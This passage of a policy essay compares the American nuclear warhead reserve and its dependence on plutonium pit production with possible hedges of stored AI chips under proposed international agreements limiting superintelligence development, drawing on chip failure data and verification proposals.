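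The Biden administration's version, the Department of Defense's *Report on the Nuclear Employment Strategy of the United States* (2024), contains no rule for sizing the reserve. It calls for a nuclear enterprise able to manage "geopolitical, technological, operational, and programmatic risks". Programmatic risk is the risk that a new weapon will arrive late, which had become a serious concern because the United States was replacing all three legs of its nuclear triad at once. The department did keep something like the fourth rule of 2013, since it planned to sustain old systems until it had fielded their replacements. The secret guidance may still include the other rules.

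The 2024 guidance changed the case for using one reserve for both purposes. It required the United States to be able to deter Russia, China and North Korea at the same time, and the department warned that the size of the force might have to change. A reserve sized for technical failure can also meet geopolitical needs only while they require no more warheads than a technical failure would. In the invented example, the limit is 700 extra warheads. In the real force, the largest failure of a single type would require about 780 replacements, while uploading the whole reserve would add more than twice that number.

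New START kept such an upload hypothetical until the treaty expired in February 2026. *(Just Like) New START is Over* (Lewis and Stein, 2026) mentioned at the time a reported handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months, which would have run out in August. If the United States now plans for a large expansion, it will size the reserve as a geopolitical hedge, with cover for a failed warhead type as a by-product, which reverses the 2013 reasoning.

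## Production capacity as the alternative to a reserve

The number of warheads the United States needs in storage also depends on how fast it could build new ones. In *National Security and Nuclear Weapons in the 21st Century*, the Departments of Defense and Energy wrote in 2008 that the large reserve was "a direct result" of the loss of American warhead production around 1990. On this view, stored warheads substitute for factories, and a country that regained its factories could give up many of its stored warheads.

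### Warhead production during the Cold War

The departments say the United States kept no significant stock of spare warheads during the Cold War, either to replace a faulty type or to enlarge the force. It designed warheads to last 10 to 15 years and routinely replaced them with new designs. Boyd (2014), in *Hedging Nuclear Deterrence*, counts more than 65 warhead types between 1945 and 1992, about one new type every nine months.

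The Rocky Flats plant in Colorado made the pits from 1952 to 1989, according to NNSA's *Environmental Impact Statement for Plutonium Pit Production at the Savannah River Site* (2020). At the height of the Cold War, the country produced between 1,000 and 2,000 a year. At that rate, making pits for the roughly 780 W76s deployed today would take five to ten months. Loading stored warheads onto submarines takes about six months, so a reserve would have saved little time if the other plants kept up and the fault didn't require a new design.

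Even while its factories were running, the government stockpiled tritium, plutonium and highly enriched uranium, rather than finished warheads, in case the plants that made these materials stopped working.

### How production ended

Rocky Flats was making pits for the W88 when it closed abruptly in 1989, after an FBI raid, because it had broken regulations. President George H. W. Bush's unilateral measures of 1991 and 1992 halted all warhead development and production, and the W88 programme ended with about a third of the planned warheads built (Scheber 2025, *Responsive Infrastructure*). As a result, there are too few W88s today to replace the W76. The United States conducted its last nuclear test in the autumn of 1992, and President Clinton extended the testing moratorium indefinitely in 1993.

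The Department of Energy moved pit work to Los Alamos and permanently closed other sites. When budgets fell, it protected the laboratories at the expense of the ageing plants, on the grounds that "the body will die without a head". The United States therefore got better at studying warheads but lost the ability to make them. In 2008 it was the only one of the five nuclear powers recognized by the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty that could not produce a new warhead, and Scheber wrote that this was still true in 2025.

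Tritium shows how a stock can bridge a gap in production. The government shut its tritium reactors in the late 1980s, shortly before arms cuts left it with a surplus of the gas from retired warheads. The existing supply was enough for some 15 years, until production resumed in 2003, when a power station in Tennessee began irradiating lithium rods.

### How much of a reserve a factory can replace

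A reserve has to cover what new production cannot supply in time. Suppose a country needs *N* warheads within *T* years, and its factories take *L* years to start up and then make *p* warheads a year. By the deadline they will have made *p*(*T* − *L*), so the reserve must supply *N* − *p*(*T* − *L*), or nothing if the factories can make enough. If the deadline comes before production starts, the reserve must supply all *N*.

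The next table applies this to a failure of the W76, with 780 deployed warheads to replace. It assumes that pits are the bottleneck and that production can start immediately.

| Pits made per year | Reserve needed if the deadline is 2 years | 5 years | 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 720 | 630 | 480 |
| 80 | 620 | 380 | 0 |
| 205 | 370 | 0 | 0 |
| 1,000 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Los Alamos is supposed to reach 30 pits a year, federal law requires 80, and the highest combined rate under study for the two planned pit plants is 205. The last row uses the lower end of the Cold War range. At 80 pits a year, the United States could do without a reserve only if it could wait almost ten years for the last replacement.

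Any delay in starting production raises these numbers. Linton Brooks, a former head of the NNSA, set a target of three to four years for designing and producing a new warhead. At 80 warheads a year, factories that started three years late would make only 160 by the end of the fifth year, and the reserve would have to be 620 instead of 380. The table also assumes that the factories drop all other work, but a plant that is replacing old pits can do that only if the replacements can wait.

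The same reasoning applies to a political need. If the United States wanted to match China's projected growth of about 100 warheads a year and its factories made 80 a year, it would have to take another 20 a year from the reserve, or 200 over a decade.

### The exchange promised since 2001

The George W. Bush administration's 2001 Nuclear Posture Review made it official policy to have a "responsive infrastructure", meaning factories and laboratories that could repair or build warheads fast enough to replace a reserve. The review grouped this infrastructure with strike forces and defences in a "New Triad", which it called for within a decade.

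In 2008 the two departments promised to rely more on factories and less on stored warheads over time. The country would have to keep more reserve warheads than it otherwise wanted until the factories had shown that they could make enough parts, "especially plutonium pits". At the time, Los Alamos could make about ten pits a year. The departments wanted 30 to 50 a year at first and 50 to 80 later, which would require a new laboratory building. They thought this could take about ten years if Congress paid for it.

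The plan also depended on the Reliable Replacement Warhead, the proposed design with wider margins, which the departments expected to be simpler to make. They wrote that once it was in service in large numbers, the United States could retire "some or all" of the warheads it kept in case of a technical failure.

The departments wanted several years of experience with the new warhead to find any defects that its designers or manufacturers had introduced. The military would presumably have kept the old types during that time, so the reserve would have shrunk only afterward. The new warhead would not have reduced the need for warheads kept in case relations with Russia or China worsened, because a more reliable design doesn't make either country less threatening.

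In *Nuclear Policy Paper Embraces Clinton Era “Lead and Hedge” Strategy*, Kristensen objected that the departments offered deeper cuts only if Congress approved new warheads. Congress had already rejected the Reliable Replacement Warhead and wanted a full review of nuclear policy before considering industrial-scale production. The departments therefore had a reason to argue that the country needed the reserve because it had no warhead factories.

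The Obama administration dropped the New Triad but repeated the promise in its 2010 review, saying that restored infrastructure would let the country "begin to shift away from retaining large numbers" of warheads as a technical hedge. Andrew Weber, an assistant secretary of defense, went further in 2013, testifying that a responsive infrastructure could deal with both technical problems and geopolitical challenges with "a substantially smaller stockpile than today's". Boyd found no rigorous analysis behind such claims, and pointed out that Weber didn't say whether the cuts would come from reserve or deployed warheads.

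The United States has made large cuts without waiting for the factories. A joint study in 2004 recommended shrinking the stockpile by more than 40 per cent by 2012, and Bush approved it. The reserve then fell by nearly a quarter between about 2014 and 2023, when the country had no regular pit production. Some of those warheads were probably surplus by any standard, so the cuts don't prove that the rest of the reserve is unnecessary.

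### The 2008 replacement timetable

The departments also calculated when the United States would finish replacing its whole stockpile at various rates of pit production:

| Total stockpile | 50 pits a year | 80 | 100 | 125 | 150 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4,500 | 2114 | 2080 | 2069 | 2060 | 2054 |
| 3,500 | 2092 | 2066 | 2058 | 2051 | 2047 |
| 2,500 | 2070 | 2052 | 2047 | 2042 | 2039 |

The estimate that making 3,500 pits would take until 2066 assumes that production would start in 2008 and that Los Alamos would gradually work up to its design rate. A new plant would then take over and run at 90 per cent efficiency from its first day, to allow for maintenance and training, so a plant rated at 80 pits a year would make 72. At that rate, 3,500 pits take about 49 years, and the slow start accounts for the other nine years between 2008 and 2066.

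The table is based on a new pit for every warhead, though the departments acknowledged that reusing old pits would change the result. It also covers routine replacement of the whole stockpile, a much bigger job than replacing one failed type. It supports adding capacity only to the extent that replacing every pit is justified.

The starting date turned out to be far too early. If production at 80 pits a year begins in 2035, with the same 90 per cent efficiency, replacing today's 3,700 warheads would take until about 2086. It would take a few years less if Los Alamos makes a useful number of pits before 2035. Nearly all current pits date from 1978 to 1989, according to Nuclear News' *NNSA to conduct NEPA review of plutonium pit production* (2025). If pits last 85 years, the lower official estimate of their minimum lifetime, the oldest will reach that age in 2063 and the youngest in 2074. By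 2074 the factories would have made about 2,800 pits, about 900 too few. If pits last 100 years, the factories would finish in time.

The reserve accounts for about half of this work. Replacing only the 1,770 deployed warheads would take until about 2060, before any pit turned 85. A reserve can make up for a lack of factories for several decades, but its pits age too, so a country that wants to keep one indefinitely will eventually need more factory capacity than it would without a reserve.

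### Pit production in 2025 and 2026

Los Alamos has found pits hard to make. Machines from Rocky Flats, run by some of the same operators, produced unacceptable welds until engineers traced the fault to the lower air pressure in the mountains of New Mexico. The laboratory took 11 years to produce its first certified W88 pit, in 2006. It made about 30 between 2007 and 2011, mainly to replace those destroyed in testing, and then stopped serial production. In 2024 it completed its first pit for the W87-1 programme that passed inspection for use in the stockpile.

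Federal law required at least 10 such pits in fiscal year 2024, 20 in 2025 and 30 in 2026. The Washington Times (2025) asked whether Los Alamos had met the requirement, and the NNSA declined to answer, citing classification. The laboratory very probably had not, since Energy Secretary Chris Wright told a House subcommittee in April 2026 that it had "just begun" production, according to Salem (2026) in *EnergySec*. Wright's goals were 100 pits during the current administration and 80 a year by 2030.

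The most detailed public evidence is in *Nuclear Security Enterprise* (2026), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. The report describes a plan to reach 30 pits a year at Los Alamos by December 2028, two years later than the NNSA expected in 2019. To meet that date, the NNSA is installing the most critical equipment first and putting off the rest, which it expects to raise costs and cause delays elsewhere. Liang reported that an NNSA official set a higher target of 60 a year by the same date in a February memo, and also wanted the capability to reach 100.

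The second plant, at the Savannah River Site in South Carolina, is being converted from a building meant for making reactor fuel. The NNSA expects to finish it between late 2031 and mid-2035, but some of its staff told the GAO they doubted the schedule. In October the agency set a cost baseline of $23.5 billion for the main building (ExchangeMonitor's *NNSA sets $23.5 billion baseline for SRPPF main building* (2026)). Special rules for this project allow the NNSA to set a baseline when the design is 60 per cent complete instead of the usual 90, so the cost could well rise again.

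A legal settlement also bars the NNSA from bringing nuclear material into the plant or installing classified equipment in the main building until it has completed an environmental review and published its decision. The decision is due by mid-2027. The preferred option in the review, the Department of Energy's *Plutonium Pit Production PEIS* (2026), is to run both sites. Los Alamos would make 30 pits a year, with "surge efforts" to 80, and Savannah River would make 50 to 125.

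Pits are only one part of a warhead. The plant at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, that will process enriched uranium for the second stage is about six years late. Its two main buildings account for $3.8 billion of the $4.8 billion in overruns that the GAO found across the NNSA's major projects under construction. In November, the NNSA announced in the Department of Energy's *U.S. Restores Key Nuclear Weapons Manufacturing Capability After 20 Years* (2026) that the country could again make a specialized weapon material at Oak Ridge. But a warhead needs every part, so the slowest plant limits how fast the country can build new ones.

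### Whether factories would replace the reserve

Factories have some advantages over stored warheads. They can correct a fault that a reserve can only work around, and they can respond to a second failure after the military has used its reserve on the first. They can also make whichever warhead type is in short supply, such as the W88.

The Cold War precedent is weaker than it looks, however, because the United States then had thousands more deployed warheads and could wait for repairs with much less danger. It also produced pits much faster. Even the highest rate now under study, 205 pits a year, is about a fifth of the lowest Cold War rate. Making 205 pits a year would allow the country to keep a smaller reserve, but it would not recreate the conditions under which the country kept none.

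Boyd also doubted that officials knew what they meant by "responsive". Brooks had called for fixing a stockpile problem within a year, but finding a solution usually takes less time than applying it, because technicians have to work on warheads spread across missiles, submarines and bomber bases. Boyd thought no factory could respond in time to a crisis like the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, which unfolded in weeks. He was right, but he thought the reserve would be too slow as well. The reserve's advantage over factories is in responding to dangers that take between several months and about ten years to develop.

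He also warned that paying for responsiveness might take money and staff from more urgent work, such as servicing deployed warheads, and this objection has held up well. Current work can also delay the capacity meant for future emergencies. Los Alamos fell behind in installing pit equipment partly because it gave priority to producing the first W87-1 pit.

The biggest practical problem is that the date for having the capacity keeps slipping. In 2001 a responsive infrastructure was supposed to be about ten years away. In 2008 the departments hoped to be making 50 to 80 pits a year in about ten years. The Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Weapon "Pit" Production* (2015) noted that a later law required 80 a year in 2027, and Congress then moved the date to 2030. By 2025 the estimate was about 2035, again ten years away. If the government had retired its reserve warheads in reliance on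 any of these dates, it would have had neither the warheads nor the factories. The 2008 rule of keeping the reserve until the factories had been shown to work was therefore sensible, although it also made each delay a reason to keep the warheads.

Spaulding and Asplund (2026) argue in *The US government's dangerous rush to produce new plutonium pits* that if the factories do succeed, faster production risks nuclear instability. Plutonium is ageing slowly, so they expect other countries to see the programme as preparation for an arms race. They also say the latest JASON study does not justify making 80 pits a year, "much less 205".

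Their argument is stronger when applied to the higher figure of 205 pits a year. The NNSA bases its requirement for 80 a year on the size of the stockpile, the replacement of ageing pits and the need for flexible manufacturing, according to a news report reprinted by the Los Alamos Study Group, a local advocacy organization. If pits last only 85 years, even 80 a year from 2035 would be slightly too slow to replace them all. But ageing alone doesn't require 205 a year, which would replace the whole stockpile by about 2055, when the oldest pits would be 77. The department has studied 205 as a maximum and has not committed to running both plants at that rate.

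Some supporters want the extra capacity because it could enlarge the force. Scheber thinks 80 a year is unlikely to be enough in the long term and wants more capacity than the current stockpile requires, as a hedge. In *America's Strategic Deterrent*, an assessment for the Heritage Foundation, Peters (2026) says the United States must be able to build warheads and delivery systems "at scale and rapidly" to strengthen deterrence in uncertain times. The NNSA's February objectives include delivering at least two "novel" weapon systems by the end of 2028. These aims differ from the exchange proposed in 2008, in which new factories would have let the country retire old warheads.

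Even if the United States made that exchange, its factories could still support a build-up, though a slower one. Uploading today's reserve would add about 1,900 warheads within a few years, and then the reserve would be used up. Factories making 205 pits a year would need more than nine years to add as many, which would give Russia and China much more warning, but the factories could then keep producing.

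## Whether stored AI chips need a hedge against technical failure

No international agreement yet requires states to store AI chips, but researchers have drafted rules for one. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group that regards AI far more capable than people as a threat to human survival, published the fullest draft in November 2025. The draft, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), proposes a coalition led by the United States and China. The coalition would ban the largest training runs (the calculations that produce new AI models) but let states keep running existing models under supervision.

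### Draft rules for surplus chips

The draft applies to any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s. The H100, made by Nvidia, was the most widely used AI chip in 2023 and 2024, and 16 of them cost about $500,000 in 2025. Within 120 days of the agreement taking effect, each state would have to find, list and gather its clusters above that size in facilities it had declared to a joint technical body. Large data centres could stay where they are and remain privately owned. States would update the list at least every 90 days and give two weeks' notice before moving any chips.

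A broken or surplus chip would count as a working one until the technical body had certified its destruction. Otherwise a state could declare working chips broken and keep them. States would also need permission to salvage parts. The United States has more freedom with its retired warheads and keeps some of them for parts.

Under these rules, chips would go into monitored storage mainly when the technical body could not tell whether a state was using them for banned work, so the rules don't create a reserve. The state would then have to switch the chips off, and inspectors or instruments would check continuously that they stayed off.

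Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, had earlier described a scheme to show that inspectors could track chips with methods much like those of nuclear treaties, but did not recommend it as policy. Under the scheme, chips of data-centre quality could be only in factories, data centres, storage sites or elimination sites, or in transit between them for a limited time. Inspectors would pick serial numbers at random from a site's declared inventory and ask to see the chips. They would also watch unwanted chips being destroyed, or else the state would have to store those chips before eliminating them, for long enough to make them unusable or obsolete. Storage of that kind is a slow way to dispose of chips, whereas a reserve is meant to keep them available for use.

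A third proposal covers chips with no built-in way to prove what they are doing. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees Part III* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) proposes that future accelerators carry a separate secure processor that could verify the chip's activity or stop it from breaking agreed rules. Millions of existing chips lack one. The paper suggests a census of these chips based on manufacturers' records, followed by registration and random inspections. Some could then go back to have the feature added. Secure devices that failed would go to a trusted facility for destruction.

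All three proposals borrow inspections, declarations and limits on transfers from nuclear arms control, but none seems to draw on the American warhead reserve. Nobody appears to have published a comparison between stored chips and reserve warheads, so the one that follows is not based on existing literature.

### Testing chips and finding faults

Keeping reserve warheads as a hedge against technical failure makes sense only if four things are true: a whole type can fail, the rest of the force can't make up for the loss, repair takes too long, and a sound substitute is in storage. Chips differ from warheads on nearly all of these points, first because they are easier to check.

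The United States has not been able to test a warhead by exploding it since 1992. An operator can test a chip without damaging it by running a calculation with a known answer, so testing large samples is practical. The US government samples only 11 warheads per family each year, whereas testing 300 stored chips would give a 95 per cent chance of finding a defect that affects 1 per cent of them. Chips in monitored storage are supposed to stay off, so inspectors would have to approve and watch each test, but the storage agreement could easily provide for that.

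Chips in use are constantly tested, and most serious faults show up, with two exceptions. The first is a part that slows down but keeps working. *MCCL* (2026), a paper on communication between chips in large clusters, notes that such a part is harder to find than one that stops, which is fairly easy to detect, and can hold up thousands of training steps. The second is silent data corruption, in which a chip gives a wrong answer without signalling an error. *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption* (2026) describes a very large simulation of faults in a GPU, the most common kind of accelerator. The errors followed patterns, which should make them easier to model. They are still a nuisance for now, and *Unix Tools and the FITO Category Mistake* (2026), an article on how computers save data, puts their rate at one every week or two in a large training run.

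Neither exception is nearly as serious as the problem with warheads, because an operator who suspects a chip is faulty can repeat the calculation on another one. Diagnosis is also improving. Google uses an AI system to diagnose faulty machines, and Wen, Markowitz and colleagues (2026) report in *HardwareDx* that the system cut downtime by 18 per cent on GPU machines and 16 per cent on machines with TPUs, Google's own accelerators.

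Losing some chips is also less serious. In a training run the chips work in step, so one failure can halt thousands of them until the operator restarts the run from a saved copy. A cluster of 16,384 chips that fails every three hours loses 8 to 17 per cent of its training time to these restarts, according to *Unix Tools*, but the run still finishes. The draft agreement would ban the largest runs anyway. Most of the permitted work would be running existing models, and a large fleet of chips can run many separate copies of a model, so a failure interrupts only one copy. A country that lost a tenth of its chips would serve roughly a tenth fewer requests, or serve them more slowly.

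### How often accelerators fail

Operators publish how often failures interrupt their work more readily than how many chips they discard. The best-known record is from Meta's training of Llama 3 on 16,384 H100s, which had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, equivalent to 17 a year for every 100 chips. Faults in the chips or the links between them caused 30 per cent of the interruptions, and faults in the chips' memory caused another 17 per cent. Together, these faults caused about 8 interruptions a year for every 100 chips.

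More recent papers also report frequent faults with mixed causes. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026), an account of running a 504-GPU cluster, cites an estimate that a 100,000-GPU cluster would have a failure about every 30 minutes, again an annual failure rate of 17 or 18 per cent per chip. *From Noisy Telemetry to Actionable Warnings* (2026) classifies the faults in maintenance records for more than 1,000 GPUs at ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. Hardware accounted for only 41 per cent of them, software for 46 per cent, and the building or its surroundings for the rest.

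Some reported failure rates are much higher. *ReviveMoE* (2026) reports that 2 to 5 per cent of the hardware in IBM's AI clusters failed each month, and that many of the failures needed repair by the supplier. This figure seems to cover all hardware, not only accelerators. The GPUs in Titan, an American supercomputer that ran from 2012 to 2019, lasted only 2.8 years on average. That average is cited in *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, which uses it to estimate how fast chips wear out.

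Other evidence, some of it collected by Sean Goedecke on his blog, suggests that chips last well. In February 2026 the head of Amazon's cloud business said it had never retired a server with A100s, the Nvidia chip that came before the H100, and Google says it has eight-year-old TPUs in constant use. Both companies have an interest in making their hardware look durable. Goedecke also found an anonymous comment about a university cluster that had lost fewer than 20 per cent of its GPUs in six years.

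| Record | What it counts | Approximate yearly rate |
|---|---|---|
| Meta's Llama 3 run | All unexpected interruptions | 17% |
| Meta's Llama 3 run | Faults in chips, their links and memory | 8% |
| IBM's AI clusters | Hardware failures | 24–60% |
| Titan, 2012–2019 | Failed GPUs | 30% |
| A university cluster | Failed GPUs | under 4% |

Many faults can be fixed by a restart or repair, without a new chip. *Terrestrial GPU Annual Failure Rate*, an anonymous calculation, assumes that about half of chip faults need a physical replacement and gives an annual rate of 4 per cent, with 6 per cent as a cautious figure. The assumed share is little more than a guess, but 5 per cent a year is a reasonable working assumption for modern chips. The true rate will vary a good deal. *Nonuniform-Tensor-Parallelism* (2025) cites a cluster of about 16,000 A100s whose failure rate varied sevenfold over time.

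All these rates come from chips in use. A switched-off chip isn't exposed to the heat and load of constant use and probably lasts longer, but none of these records show how much longer.

### Replacement from the factory

At a failure rate of 5 per cent a year, current production could replace a year's worth of the world's failed AI chips in a couple of weeks. Analysts compare different chips by converting them into "H100-equivalents", the number of H100s with the same peak speed. Companies that sell accelerators had delivered a total of more than 15 million H100-equivalents by early 2026, according to *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the growth of computing for AI. Five per cent of 15 million is 750,000. The five largest designers shipped about 4.5 million in the last quarter of 2025 alone, going by the figures in Voronoi's *Ranked The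 Companies That Sell the Most AI Chips*.

Production has grown since. Epoch AI's *AI chips* estimates that Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPUs, shipped about 800,000 of them in the third quarter of 2026, with the computing power of 2 million H100s. Across the industry, the computing power sold each quarter has been growing about 2.5-fold a year. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* doesn't subtract retired chips from its running total, on the grounds that they make little difference when growth is this fast.

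The largest difference between chips and warheads is how quickly replacements can be made. The United States keeps a large warhead reserve partly because it can make so few pits, whereas accelerator factories make thousands of chips a day. The third premise of the technical argument, that replacement would take too long, is therefore false for ordinary chip failures as long as the factories stay open.

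### Spares for 100,000 chips

Suppose a state runs 100,000 accelerators under an agreement and 5 per cent of them fail permanently each year. To keep 100,000 running, it needs 5,000 replacements a year, or 15,000 over three years. The yearly need stays the same because the replacements fail at the same rate as the originals.

With this many chips, chance would almost always move the number of failures over three years by no more than about 300 from the expected 15,000. Uncertainty about the failure rate matters more. The state would need 12,000 replacements at a rate of 4 per cent a year and 24,000 at 8 per cent.

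It wouldn't have to hold all of them at the start. If new chips take three months to arrive, it needs about 1,250 in stock, plus a small margin, and can order more as it uses them. *AIReSim* (2026) presents a simulator that estimates how many spares a cluster needs from its failure rate and repair time. Training runs can need more spares. Cui (2025), in *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems*, studied two and a half years of errors on an American supercomputer and projected that large clusters would need 5 to 20 per cent more machines than the work requires. Most of the extra machines would stand in for those temporarily out of action, so that a synchronized job doesn't have to wait.

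All of this is maintenance, so the 15,000 chips serve the same purpose as DoD's logistics warheads, the spares that replace individual warheads of the same type. If the whole design turned out to be unusable, the spare chips would be unusable too, and the state would have 115,000 chips it could not run. A technical hedge against that would be chips of a different design, with up to as much computing power as the 100,000 in use.

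Spares are also fairly easy to fit into an agreement. Inspectors could release one chip from storage for each broken one they saw destroyed. The number in use would then never rise, and the draft rule on broken chips already requires a certificate for each chip destroyed.

### A flaw in the verification features of a chip family

Chips in the same family, like warheads of the same type, share a design and its weaknesses. Titan's replacement GPUs, installed in 2017, lasted noticeably longer than the originals, which suggests that the first batch had some weakness. *SIGMA* (2025) reports that disruptions on newly introduced accelerators were frequent enough to reduce the computing power available. But these faults appear early, when thousands of customers are running the chips day and night and the manufacturer is still making them and can correct the design, whereas the fear with warheads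 is that a fault will appear decades after the factory has closed.

The closest counterpart to a failed warhead type is a family of chips that still work but that inspectors can no longer trust. Suppose an agreement lets a state use a family of chips because each one has a feature that reports what it is doing. If researchers then find a flaw in that feature, the reports from every chip in the family become doubtful at once. The draft agreement requires chips to be switched off if the technical body cannot verify their use, so the whole family would go out of service even though the chips still worked. The B28 bomb likewise went out of use in Europe for a time while still in working order.

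Such a flaw is quite likely in the first generation of these features. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, warn that existing chips may not be secure enough against a well-resourced state, and that most of the methods they review need years of research. Aarne and Petrie add that commercial chip designers work in a hurry, which tends to reduce security testing, and that their customers are poorly placed to judge how secure the chips are. A feature can also break. On the supercomputer that Cui studied, the hardware component most prone to errors was a newly introduced control processor inside the GPU.

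The loss could be large, because a few designs dominate the market. Nvidia supplied about 65 per cent of the computing power that the five largest designers shipped in the last quarter of 2025, and one chip, the B300, made up more than half of what Nvidia was selling. The B300 alone therefore provided at least about a third of that computing power.

Even so, the state would have several ways to keep the chips running. New software alone would fix some flaws. If the flaw is in the hardware, inspectors could use methods that don't rely on the chip. The draft lists cameras, measurements of power use, inspectors on site, and repeating a declared calculation to check the declared result. Operators could also connect the chips with slower cables, which leave enough capacity to run a model but too little to train a large one. Scher and Thiergart think that greater physical access can often make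 up for missing technology.

These substitutes would work worst at secret sites. The draft would let sensitive facilities rely more on automatic methods and admit foreign inspectors less often. A state might have accepted the agreement for a military data centre only because the built-in feature kept inspectors out. If the feature failed, the state would have to choose between letting them in and switching the chips off. Any case for this kind of hedge is strongest at such sites, which presumably hold only a fraction of a country's chips.

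Repairing chips would be much faster than repairing a warhead. Refurbishing the W76 warhead took ten years. Scher and Thiergart estimate that researchers could design and test one kind of secure processor in under two years and then fit it to existing chips. Scher and colleagues think refitting could take one to two years if inspectors already know where the chips are, though a chip with the mechanism built in from the start might take four. These are forecasts for technology that nobody has deployed on this scale, and the history of pit production is a reason to distrust such forecasts.

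### What a substitute design would need

The last premise, that the reserve contains a sound substitute, depends on what the designs have in common. AMD, Amazon and China's Huawei all sell or use their own accelerators, and CRN's *Broadcom Q3 Results* reports that in 2026 Broadcom began shipping both a new TPU and the first chip designed for OpenAI. But chips from different companies could carry the same verification feature. Aarne and Petrie want an international body to settle on a standard design that every government trusts. If every manufacturer adopted it, one flaw could disqualify all the chip families at once, and a reserve of another company's chips would be useless. The federation raised the same objection to a joint warhead for land-based and submarine missiles.

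A true substitute therefore needs a different verification feature as well as a different chip. Aarne and Petrie describe another way to get some of the same protection, for states that don't trust each other enough to share a design. Two rival blocs would each supply a security processor, and every chip would carry both and work only while the two processors agreed. A hidden flaw in one processor would then not be enough to defeat the check, so discovering one need not put the whole chip family out of use. The second processor would add some cost and be one more part that can break and lock the chip.

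The substitute must also be able to do the original's job. A warhead of the wrong shape doesn't fit a missile, but an accelerator of another make can usually run the same model after programmers adapt the software. *SIGMA*'s account of new platforms suggests that switching would still be difficult. A state that wanted such a reserve would do well to run the second design in ordinary service for a while before storing it, much as the US government planned to do with the Reliable Replacement Warhead.

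Running several designs at once may be better than storing any. Take a state with 100,000 chips, 60,000 of family A and 40,000 of family B, that wants at least 70,000 working even if one family fails. If it loses A, it needs 30,000 stored Bs, and if it loses B, it needs 10,000 stored As, so its reserve is 40,000 chips. If it instead split its fleet equally among four families with unrelated verification features, losing any one would leave 75,000, and it would need no reserve. The United States can't do this with warheads, since it has only the types it built before 1991 and the missiles that fit them. A chip buyer can do it with the next order, and avoid paying for stored chips that lose value as newer ones appear.

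### If chip production stops

The discussion so far assumes working factories, but an agreement might restrict them. The draft by Scher and colleagues contains two such provisions and mentions a third possibility, and each would affect the need for stored chips differently.

The first provision would halt production at any factory until inspectors could monitor it. If that took a year, the state in the example would need 5,000 spares to last that long. This stock would be larger than before, but it would still be for ordinary maintenance.

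The second would let the coalition limit yearly production to what states need to replace ageing chips, with modest growth for approved uses. States would then need few spares for normal failures, but the limit could be far too low if a whole chip family were lost. Suppose the limit allowed a state to replace a fifth of its fleet each year, and a flaw disqualified half the fleet. Replacing that half would take two and a half years, even if every new chip replaced a disqualified one and no other chip wore out. If the limit covered only normal failures of 5 per cent a year, replacement would take ten years, as long as the W76 refurbishment. The remedy is a clause allowing extra production after a certified loss. Production could recover quickly if the factories had kept their capacity, though Epoch AI's *Data Insights* found that the supply of memory and advanced packaging, not of the processors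 themselves, held back output in 2025. Different designs use the same supplies of both, so capacity freed by the disqualified family might help produce its replacement.

The third possibility is a ban on all new AI chips, which Scher and colleagues mention as a fallback if monitoring the factories proved impossible. A ban would bring chips much closer to the position of American warheads since 1991. If 5 per cent of chips failed each year, a fleet without replacements would shrink by half in about 13 years; at 8 per cent, it would take about eight. Scher and colleagues say a halt might have to last for decades, so 20 years is a plausible period to plan for. Keeping 100,000 chips running that long at the 5 per cent rate would take 100,000 spares, and more if chips also deteriorate in storage. Even a stock that large would be a supply of spares rather than a hedge against technical failure.

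A ban would also strengthen the case for a true hedge, because no factory could supply a different design if a chip family could no longer be verified. The need for a hedge would be smaller if the state could refit its chips, which might still be possible because a ban on accelerators need not cover the small security processors used to repair them. A state could also reduce the need by spreading its fleet over several chip families before the ban began. A state that had neither refitted its chips nor diversified its fleet, and that depended on its chips for hospitals or payments, would have good technical grounds for storing a second design.

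The size of that store would depend on how much computing the state could tolerate losing. The other parties would have reason to keep the store small, since the state could also use the chips in a breakout. They could ask the state to divide its fleet among more chip families first, and agree only to a store that covers the remaining risk.

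## Whether stored AI chips need a hedge against the collapse of an agreement

The counterpart of the geopolitical hedge would be a stock of AI chips that would let a state resume AI development if a rival withdrew from an agreement or cheated on it. Suppose the United States and China have both stopped large training runs and put surplus chips into monitored storage. If American inspectors later found a hidden data centre in China, or Beijing announced that it was leaving the agreement, the American government would take its chips out of storage and start training again.

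The case for storing AI chips as a hedge depends on the same four claims as the case for reserve warheads. The first is that a change in relations between states could leave a state with too little computing power. The second is that the change would come faster than the state could get new chips, and the third is that it would come slowly enough for the state to restart its stored ones. The fourth is that restarting the stored chips, or being able to, would make the state safer.

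### Cold storage in Plan A

The closest thing to such a reserve in the literature is part of *AI 2040: Plan A*, a 2026 scenario from the AI Futures Project, a research group led by former OpenAI employee Daniel Kokotajlo. In the scenario, the United States and China agree in 2029 not to race to superintelligence, AI far more capable than people. Plan A lets both countries greatly increase their computing power, whereas the draft by Scher and colleagues would allow a cap on chip production.

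In a July interview with 80,000 Hours, *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, Kokotajlo warned that a country a year away from superintelligence in 2029 might be only a month away in 2033, because it would have so many more chips. If the deal collapsed, the new race would be much faster than the one the deal had stopped. Kokotajlo therefore wants each country to be able to destroy the other's new data centres. The chips could need a regular code from the rival to keep working. The United States could also build its new sites in Mongolia, and China could build its own in Canada. The rival could easily seize these sites, and the owner would wreck the chips first to keep the rival from taking them.

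Both countries would then fall back on what *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A*, written by one of the plan's co-authors, calls "cold storage" stashes. These would hold a smaller amount of computing power, divided according to the balance before the deal. *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, a critique by a research group called Forethought that studies the transition to advanced AI, puts the shares at 80 per cent for the United States, 8 per cent for China and 12 per cent for everyone else. Plan A's reserve is therefore also a ceiling, because it fixes how much each side would have left after a collapse, whereas no treaty ever capped the American warhead reserve.

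### The best case for a reserve

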